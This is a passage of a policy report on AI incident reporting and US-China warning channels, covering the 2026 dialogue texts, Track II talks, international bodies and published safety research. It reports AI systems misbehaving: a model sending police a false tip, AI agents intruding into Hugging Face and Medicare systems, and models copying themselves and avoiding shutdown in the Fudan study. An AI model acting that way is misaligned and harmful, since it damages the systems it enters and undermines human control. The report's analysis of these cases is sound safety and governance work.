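No Chinese company is known to take part in a comparable exchange, with either American or Chinese firms. A Beijing laboratory that noticed its model copying itself might therefore have no established exchange for warning even a competitor in the same city.

Some developers have also promised to tell their governments about dangerous abilities before any incident. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy committed it to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level requires. Such a promise can warn the government earlier than any of the laws, but the company can rewrite it, and the warning goes only to the U.S. government.

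### What the governments still miss

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery don't make companies discover incidents sooner. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay the police complained about came before a 15-day or 72-hour deadline would have started to run. The federal practices address this more directly than the state laws, because companies that follow them watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work.

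It is also hard to tell whether the reporting rules are producing reports. One test in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether officials have published records of specific AI incidents they received or handled since 2024. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law requires the state to anonymise and aggregate it.

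An American developer might report an incident to emergency planners in California, financial regulators in New York and security agencies in Washington, and there is no guarantee that any of them would pass the report to the diplomats who deal with Beijing. California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which would reduce the duplication if the federal government wrote one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work.

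China's reporting deadlines are short and its reporting lines are fairly clear, but they are designed for damaged networks and illegal content. If a Chinese model escaped its test environment and was contained again without doing measurable damage, Chinese officials could truthfully tell Washington that they knew of no incident.

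## What have Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other?

Washington and Beijing have put very little in writing about whether to tell each other about a serious AI incident. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but in their announcements neither promised to report any particular kind of event. Reaching this agreement took more than two years because an earlier attempt had stalled after one meeting.

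### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a formal AI dialogue in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. No second meeting followed. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the results as limited.

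In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was valuable, but each government could keep it without telling the other anything. It also did not cover civilian AI, such as a coding agent that deletes customers' files or a model that escapes from its test environment.

Officials did not meet about AI again until 28 months after Geneva, by which time Donald Trump had replaced Biden. The revival began with Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two leaders agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a broader agreement on "strategic stability" and announces that Xi would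 visit Washington in the autumn, which gave officials a date to work towards. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the summit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. That modest claim is probably fair, since the leaders had only agreed to talk.

News of a September meeting came out on 21 July (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, and that the Treasury would lead the American side.

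### The American proposal in New York

On Sunday 20 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of certain AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes these as incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

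Leaving chips out was probably sensible, given what had happened in Geneva. It let the two sides discuss warnings without first settling their biggest quarrel over AI. But it meant Beijing would get no concession on its main complaint in return for sharing information.

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI exchanges within the two countries' consultations on economic and trade issues, which explains why a finance minister was negotiating about AI. The trade teams meet often and know each other, which is an advantage for a new and fragile subject. But they do not investigate AI failures, and none of the agencies that wrote the federal guidance on AI incidents belongs to the Treasury. A dispute over tariffs might also interrupt the talks on AI.

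Asia Times (2026) reported that before the talks began, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected more American controls whatever the talks produced.

### Two texts and two names

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries should use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it. Both remarks appear in Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russia's state news agency.

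The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's list followed on Saturday, and the news agency Xinhua carried it as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each list covers AI incidents and the new dialogue in three sentences, and the two versions match almost word for word.

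| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
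| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on the name |

The officials evidently settled the wording together, and each government then adapted it. The two versions differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", and the White House said Xi had agreed to do the same, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A day later the Chinese government published its own list, which did not use the new term.

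The White House plainly uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, but specialists have long used the word for systems that far surpass human abilities. By that definition, a coding agent that wipes a company's files would not count as an "SI incident". A Chinese official who had only the American text and took the term literally could conclude that the channel was for a very rare kind of event. The two governments could fix this with one line in a shared glossary. Unofficial expert dialogues have been doing this sort of groundwork for years.

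The dates differ too. The American phrase "by November", unlike "in November", could mean October, and Sputnik translated it into Chinese as "before November 2026". Both governments call the meeting the "next" exchange, which makes most sense if they count the New York talks as the first.

Both texts describe the channel itself in the same way, as something the governments agreed to establish. That weekend, neither government announced that a line was open or gave a date for opening one.

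AI is seventh on China's list of eight results. In a separate item below the list, the two militaries undertook to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If an AI system aboard a naval drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, officers might reasonably use the military line, the AI channel, both or neither.

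### What neither government has spelled out

Four practical matters are missing from both texts:

- which incidents should trigger a message;
- who sends, receives and assesses it;
- how quickly the other side must answer;
- what either side does next.

Within hours, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Almost eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

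Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that one of its AI agents has entered an American hospital's network and is still there. Nobody has been hurt. The laboratory tells its regulator, and someone in Beijing must decide whether this counts as an incident to report through the channel.

The American descriptions of the threshold would not help an official much in deciding whether to send the warning. In New York, Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, and an intrusion into one hospital's network may or may not do that. The September texts refer to incidents without qualification, so an intrusion would seem to qualify. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", which is somewhere between the two. An official could use any of these phrases to justify sending the warning, and at least two of them to justify keeping quiet.

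If Beijing did decide to send a warning, it would need to know whom to contact. The trade negotiators have each other's details, but the hospital needs a security team that can find the agent and cut off its access. Without a named office on the American side, the message might wait until Monday. The two sides would also need to agree on a time for a reply. Otherwise, if Beijing heard nothing, it could not tell whether the Americans were working on the problem, had not read the message or suspected a trick. Even between allies, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for more than a day.

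It is also unclear whose models the channel covers. According to EconoTimes, Bessent suggested that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". Read strictly, this means each country would report only on its own companies' products. Washington could not then have sent a warning about the Hugging Face breach until OpenAI recognised that its own models were responsible. Each warning would also be an admission of fault. Bessent may not have meant it so narrowly.

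### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, and that its purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.

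This goes further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. It is also the part of the plan that would matter most to engineers, because two governments that compared testing methods could learn from dangerous behaviour that never caused an emergency. A channel for serious incidents would carry almost no near misses. But this was an American expectation, stated in a speech to an American audience, and the Chinese government's September text has no equivalent.

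Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

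The two governments then emphasised different things. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent announced on CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement.

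AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a human, which would allow an autonomous weapon to act alone in a small engagement. Either version extends the 2024 nuclear pledge to other weapons. Like that pledge, it concerns how each country behaves, so neither country has to send the other any information to keep it.

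It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Xinhua's and AsiaOne's reports mention neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation about AI as the exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met separately. It is also unclear from these reports whether anyone can send a message through the channel yet.

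Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists two trade topics for that meeting: cuts in import duties and the future of a tariff truce. Xinhua says the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". That plan could include the details of the AI channel, though neither government has said it will. A wider agreement on AI at the summit looks unlikely, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

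### A real step or a symbolic one?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, gives a good reason to take the September agreement seriously. Wang told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), that working-level contacts and crisis-management arrangements suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That matters because warm relations between two presidents can end with a bad phone call or an election. On this view, officials assigned to the job can settle the details later.

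Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, make a related point in the title of a piece they wrote as the Washington summit ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. People who have spoken several times about small matters are more likely to believe one another about a large one. The Geneva talks stopped after one meeting, too soon to build such a habit. Beijing has also endorsed the new dialogue since the summit. Anadolu Agency reported the endorsement two days after the texts appeared, in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

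The case that the agreement is mostly symbolic comes more from reporters who noticed its gaps and from American officials' own remarks than from declared opponents. The Associated Press called the Chinese statement "light on details" and said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes him rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

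These remarks damage the channel less than they seem to, because Kratsios was objecting to shared control, which a voluntary message does not create. A government can refuse every international rule on AI and still want to know that a rival's AI agent is running out of control in its hospitals' computer systems. Reluctance to add guardrails is a bigger problem, because a government that requires little of its developers will know of fewer incidents to report.

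Bessent's interview after Shenzhen is more worrying. He said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, the sort of problem that two governments with an incident channel might discuss. As a defence, he recommended that American laboratories keep their technological lead. He may have been speaking for a domestic audience, but he had negotiated the channel himself, and two months after the agreement he did not suggest using it to address the attacks.

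The September agreement matters because both governments published the same commitment and assigned senior people to it, which they had not done before for AI incidents. But it doesn't yet set up a way for them to tell each other anything. A Chinese official with a warning to send that Saturday night would still have to work out what counts as reportable, whom to call and how long to wait, and would break no published promise by saying nothing.

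## Can experts, third countries and international bodies carry warnings?

Neither the US nor China has published a contact point for the incident channel, but American and Chinese experts have met regularly and unofficially to discuss AI since 2019. Several countries and international bodies also offer the two sides somewhere to meet. These contacts are fairly good for spreading definitions, testing methods and general concerns about risk. They are poorly suited to urgent warnings, mostly because no developer or government is required to tell the participants about an incident before it becomes public.

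### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, held their first round of talks on AI and national security in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, about one every six months, according to CISS. The members include academics, think-tank researchers and former officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and the Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts. The teams meet in neutral countries, and two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the work, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

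Several members explained their methods at a public Brookings event in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The teams published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off the conversations. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, and Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought the ones on how AI systems can fail were perhaps the most valuable. Those memos made it harder for each country to believe that the other didn't understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway, a belief that gives both a reason to cut corners.

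A memo of this kind could explain that a coding agent may delete files when it misreads an instruction, but it would be much less likely to name the company whose agent did so last week.

The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, never revealed whether the country that suffered the accident was the United States or China. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. These arrangements let members discuss a dangerous AI failure without having to admit that their own country might cause it.

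Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, first published in August 2024. It sets the two governments' official definitions side by side and explains the differences, without trying to write shared definitions. It started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". An official who has read it is less likely to misunderstand a message from the other capital.

*AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of both teams that Brookings published in 2026, comes closer to the subject of warnings. Kyle Chan, on the American side, proposed that the two countries share information on people who try to misuse AI models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. He also proposed formal and informal emergency lines. Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, broadly agreed but preferred to begin with small steps such as limited technical exchanges between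 regulators. The essays report no new cases of misuse.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, who publish joint statements under their own names. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so their governments can't easily dismiss them as alarmists.

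*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a three-day meeting in Venice where scientists worked on a statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The scientists proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on model registration, incident reporting, "tripwires" and contingency plans. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, suggests that countries could enforce safety standards by denying market access to those who ignore them.

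A group that included leading Chinese and Western scientists endorsed international incident reporting two years before the two governments agreed to set up a channel. The scientists had no authority to start one themselves, and signing a statement in favour of incident reporting does not commit a scientist's institution to report anything.

### Did governments listen?

The strongest case for the influence of unofficial talks is Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reached the same understanding, which Brookings published shortly before the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the teams' dialogue with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

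The order of events fits that claim but does not prove it. The two governments could have reached the same conclusion on their own, since both have an interest in preventing a machine from starting a nuclear war. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government adopted the policy for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

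In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), the same two writers had earlier credited the dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. Any such preparation was incomplete. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in the dialogue, has called the meeting "shambolic".

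The main evidence that IDAIS has influenced government policy is a remark by Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor who co-convened the Venice meeting. Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements when writing policy, but did not name a specific one.

Most of these claims come from people involved in the talks or from the institutions that ran them, but they are plausible. Former officials know whom to call, and CISS does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. The talks probably helped both governments see that a nuclear statement was possible. But that took five years, and an engineer dealing with a runaway AI agent on the network needs an answer the same day.

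### What experts can and cannot pass on

Besides definitions and methods, experts can pass on impressions that no official would put in writing. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current techniques would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, replied that Chinese experts argued fiercely about it. This exchange would have been useful to an American listener, because a laboratory that considers a danger remote has less reason to test for it.

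They can also draw attention to findings that are already public and explain which ones to take seriously. That helps when a laboratory publishes a long technical report and nobody in the other country's ministries has time to read it.

Unreleased details of an incident belong to a company or a government, and an employee who mentions them over dinner in Munich may lose their job or break the law. The best-placed person for such a conversation might be someone like Meserole, who by January 2025 ran the Frontier Model Forum. American companies now share information on dangerous capabilities through the Forum, but anyone running it would presumably need the companies' permission to pass that information on.

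Experts can't commit their governments to anything either. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, told Brookings in July 2026 that such talks explore ideas, not policies, and leave governments with "total deniability". This makes the talks easy for governments to tolerate, but it also means that an expert's promise that Washington will warn Beijing about the next incident is only a prediction.

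The choice of subjects is also a problem. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 American and Chinese documents to find common ground, and sets aside topics that seem too sensitive. This is a sensible way to keep people talking, but it would probably exclude a recent incident at a leading laboratory where a security flaw may still be open, because such an incident is extremely sensitive.

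### Fewer chances to meet

Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to deal with each other directly. Researchers worry that joining a technical discussion could make later travel harder or cause political, regulatory or reputational trouble for their employers. Xiao wants safe places for them to disagree openly and compare methods, online or in third countries.

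Xiao gives no figures for the decline and, as someone who helps run one of these dialogues, has an interest in protecting them. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have kept up their pace, with 11 rounds by January 2025 and three more by June 2026. The loss may be greater among working researchers, who have no foundation to arrange meetings in neutral countries for them. That would be bad for warnings, because researchers are more likely than former diplomats to recognise a new kind of failure.

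Politics also hinders the established talks. Xiao said in 2025 that the talks became harder whenever Washington imposed more sanctions. In 2026, Xiao asked both governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue.

### China with Europe, and Russia with the West

CISS has a second unofficial dialogue, with Europe. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four rounds in 2024 and 2025. Participants came from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the results.

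In one scenario, a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship. The participants noticed that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate about such an accident, which could make it escalate. They recommended more information exchange so that both sides could respond in time to incidents, including technical vulnerabilities. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign-policy officials as observers, who would then hear the recommendations directly.

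The European line has one advantage over the American one, because the EU's AI Act already provides a legal route for sharing confidential reports with foreign regulators. The unofficial talks could help prepare the confidentiality agreement that the Act requires, but they concentrated on military AI, which the Act does not cover.

There is much less evidence for a channel between Russia and the West, and most of it concerns nuclear weapons. Xiao told the Brookings audience that the five recognised nuclear powers, which include Russia, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The AI glossary followed that example. In the June 2026 report from Tsinghua CISS, Sun Chenghao suggested that Washington and Beijing encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Russian and Western developers would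 not learn about failed AI systems through either the nuclear glossary or this proposal.

### Third countries and international bodies

A third party could bring the rivals together, or it could receive a warning from one and pass it to the other. Most of the candidates can do the first. To pass on warnings, they would need a supply of fresh incident reports and some standing with both countries.

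| Possible relay | Do the US and China both take part? | What it can carry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | It is a host, not a membership body | Research priorities and introductions | It depends on what others choose to tell it |
| UN scientific panel | Its members are individual experts, not governments | Published evidence | It reports once a year, with occasional briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Statements by governments | The next session is in May 2027 |
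| OECD incident monitor | The US is an OECD member; China is not | Sorted news reports | It covers only what the press has reported |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The US joined at the launch; China did not | Research and testing methods | China is outside it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China leads it; the US has not joined | Cooperation among its members | It has no Western members |
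| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Both belong to the G20, where Britain will seek agreement | Prompt incident reports from developers | Nobody has agreed to it yet |

Singapore has contributed by organising research. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics including how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system and how to build secure testing facilities. At a session on middle powers in February, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already stressed the need to update the consensus and improve testing tools, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. With common tests, a Chinese laboratory could check an American finding on its own model, but someone would first have to tell it about the finding.

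The United Nations has the widest membership, and all 193 member states could attend its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States sent only a senior adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity above safety, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

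A 40-member scientific panel advises the dialogue. Its first report describes problems such as chatbots that flatter users and worsen severe mental illness. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This should help readers in both Washington and Beijing trust the reports. An annual report can share lessons that will still matter next year, but it is too slow for warning companies about flaws they need to fix immediately.

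The OECD's monitor is faster, but it draws on news stories that a Chinese engineer could read without it. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, may provide better information. Its leaders discussed incident sharing in France in June, and officials have updated its voluntary reporting framework for AI developers and encouraged them to use the OECD's incident categories. But the leaders' final texts did not mention the framework, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

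The network of government AI safety institutes looks like the most natural channel for technical warnings, but its founders left China out, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. A warning that one institute sends to the others therefore stays among countries that already share information. The members do have people who could understand an incident report, since the network began in November 2024 with a plan to share research on risks and agree on good testing practice.

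Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization has the opposite gap, since none of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July is Western. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which speakers called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. It may develop working committees that handle incidents, but for now a Chinese warning sent through it would not reach an American developer.

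The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. One of its four parts is that governments and the public should hear about risks, and that developers should be "quick to report incidents". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also says that Britain will offer other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which will publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

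An advantage of this proposal is that public reports also reach rivals, so no diplomat has to decide whether to share them with Beijing. However, the announcement does not say how quickly developers should report, whether near misses count, or whether a government that receives a confidential report should pass it on. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to OpenAI's, but the announcement mentions no Chinese developer. The American request that the G20 stay out of AI governance is another obstacle.

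A third country can also have its own news to share. Australia did more than any of these bodies to spread word of the Medicare breach, because it was the victim and its prime minister spoke about it publicly.

### The first 48 hours

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a favourable test of whether an expert with friends in both countries could make up for a missing official channel, because it happened during a month full of international AI meetings. The UN dialogue in Geneva ended four days before OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and another UN summit there ended one day before the agents did so. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, for which the organisers expected more than 1,400 guests, ran from 17 to 20 July.

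An American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with a trusted colleague in Beijing could not have done anything in the first 48 hours, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and Hugging Face was still dealing with the intruder.

The first real opportunity came on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its account. Over the next two days the American could have sent it to the colleague in Beijing, who might have known which engineers to call, confirmed that it was serious and suggested that Chinese laboratories check their own test environments. That would have been useful, especially if nobody there would otherwise have read the account. But the American could not have said whose model it was, and everything else was already public. An American guest at the Shanghai conference could have spoken to a Chinese developer in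 person, but would have known no more.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. A well-informed contact inside the company could therefore have given Beijing only about a day's extra notice, and would have had to break confidence or get permission very quickly to do so. The warning signs from May and June would have been far more valuable, but OpenAI's own teams had failed to connect them.

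An expert go-between would have been more useful in the Medicare breach. In the four weeks before OpenAI wrote to a public inbox, an expert who knew both organisations could have found the right official with one phone call. If an American company had to tell a Chinese ministry that its agent had entered a government server, a trusted go-between could also explain that the message was a warning and not a trick, but the company would first have to decide to send it.

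Personal contacts help most when somebody already has the facts and wants to share them. People who run unofficial talks seem to accept this limit. Sun calls the talks a "supplementary channel", and Xiao, after seven years of such talks, wants the two governments to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao wants this because companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, but only governments have the authority to manage a national crisis.

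## How much crosses through papers, safety reports and open models?

Publication carries far more information between the two blocs than any other channel. Unofficial talks depend on somebody confiding in a go-between, but anyone can read a published paper. When a laboratory posts a safety report online, its rivals can read it as soon as its allies can. American export rules generally exempt research that is already public.

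Chinese research on frontier AI safety is also growing. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that studies AI safety in China, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Its count was about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A paper that proposes a new safety method is useful to a rival, but to be warned of a danger, the rival needs developers to describe how their own models failed.

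### What developers publish about their own models

Developers usually describe such failures in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and known faults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. All three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) were American or American-owned. They also lead the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts, one based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026.

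| Company | Home | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C+ | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | US | D- | D |
| Z.ai | China | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | D- |

The information-sharing grade also covers areas like lobbying and voluntary pledges, so it only roughly measures how much a company reveals about failures. xAI scores no higher than Z.ai or Alibaba, so nationality doesn't fully explain the grades.

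The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, or 95% of the total. An American reader would therefore have learned nothing from the developers about the safety of those models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

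### The Fudan self-replication study

The American companies OpenAI and Google had tested whether their models could copy themselves, and had reported the lowest level of risk. But in December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper finding that two weaker models could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*).

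Researchers connected Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B to a program that let each model type commands into a computer, and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 9 out of 10 trials and Llama in 5 out of 10. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama didn't work out how to do it, and in one failed trial a system shut down its own model by mistake.

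Pan and colleagues concluded that AI had crossed a "red line", a limit that developers and scientists had agreed it should not pass. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves. Each model started in a folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. A model escaping from a company would have to get its weights past security, find another suitable computer and avoid notice. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model copied itself to a second machine, but over a local network the researchers had set up. They also staged the test of shutdown avoidance by adding code that instructed the model to copy itself when someone tried to turn it off.

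Ten trials are also too few to give a precise rate, because five successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Even so, the study contained a useful warning. Meta and Alibaba could learn that their models would copy themselves on request, and could train later versions to refuse. OpenAI and Google could learn that a modest change to the test might matter, because Pan and colleagues mostly followed those two companies' published methods but prompted the models to plan three steps ahead.

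A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Other Chinese evaluators were less alarmed. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) found that no model it tested had crossed a red line. For self-replication and scheming, it placed most models in its green zone and some reasoning models in yellow, an early warning. In November 2026 Concordia AI judged that a much newer DeepSeek model had only limited ability to replicate itself. These evaluators used different tests, so their results don't show whether the danger has grown or shrunk, but they do suggest that copying files on request is much easier than escaping.

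### Western findings in Chinese laboratories

The Fudan group built on American methods, and later Chinese work on self-replication also draws on Western research. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), for example, cites RepliBench, a British test of self-replication.

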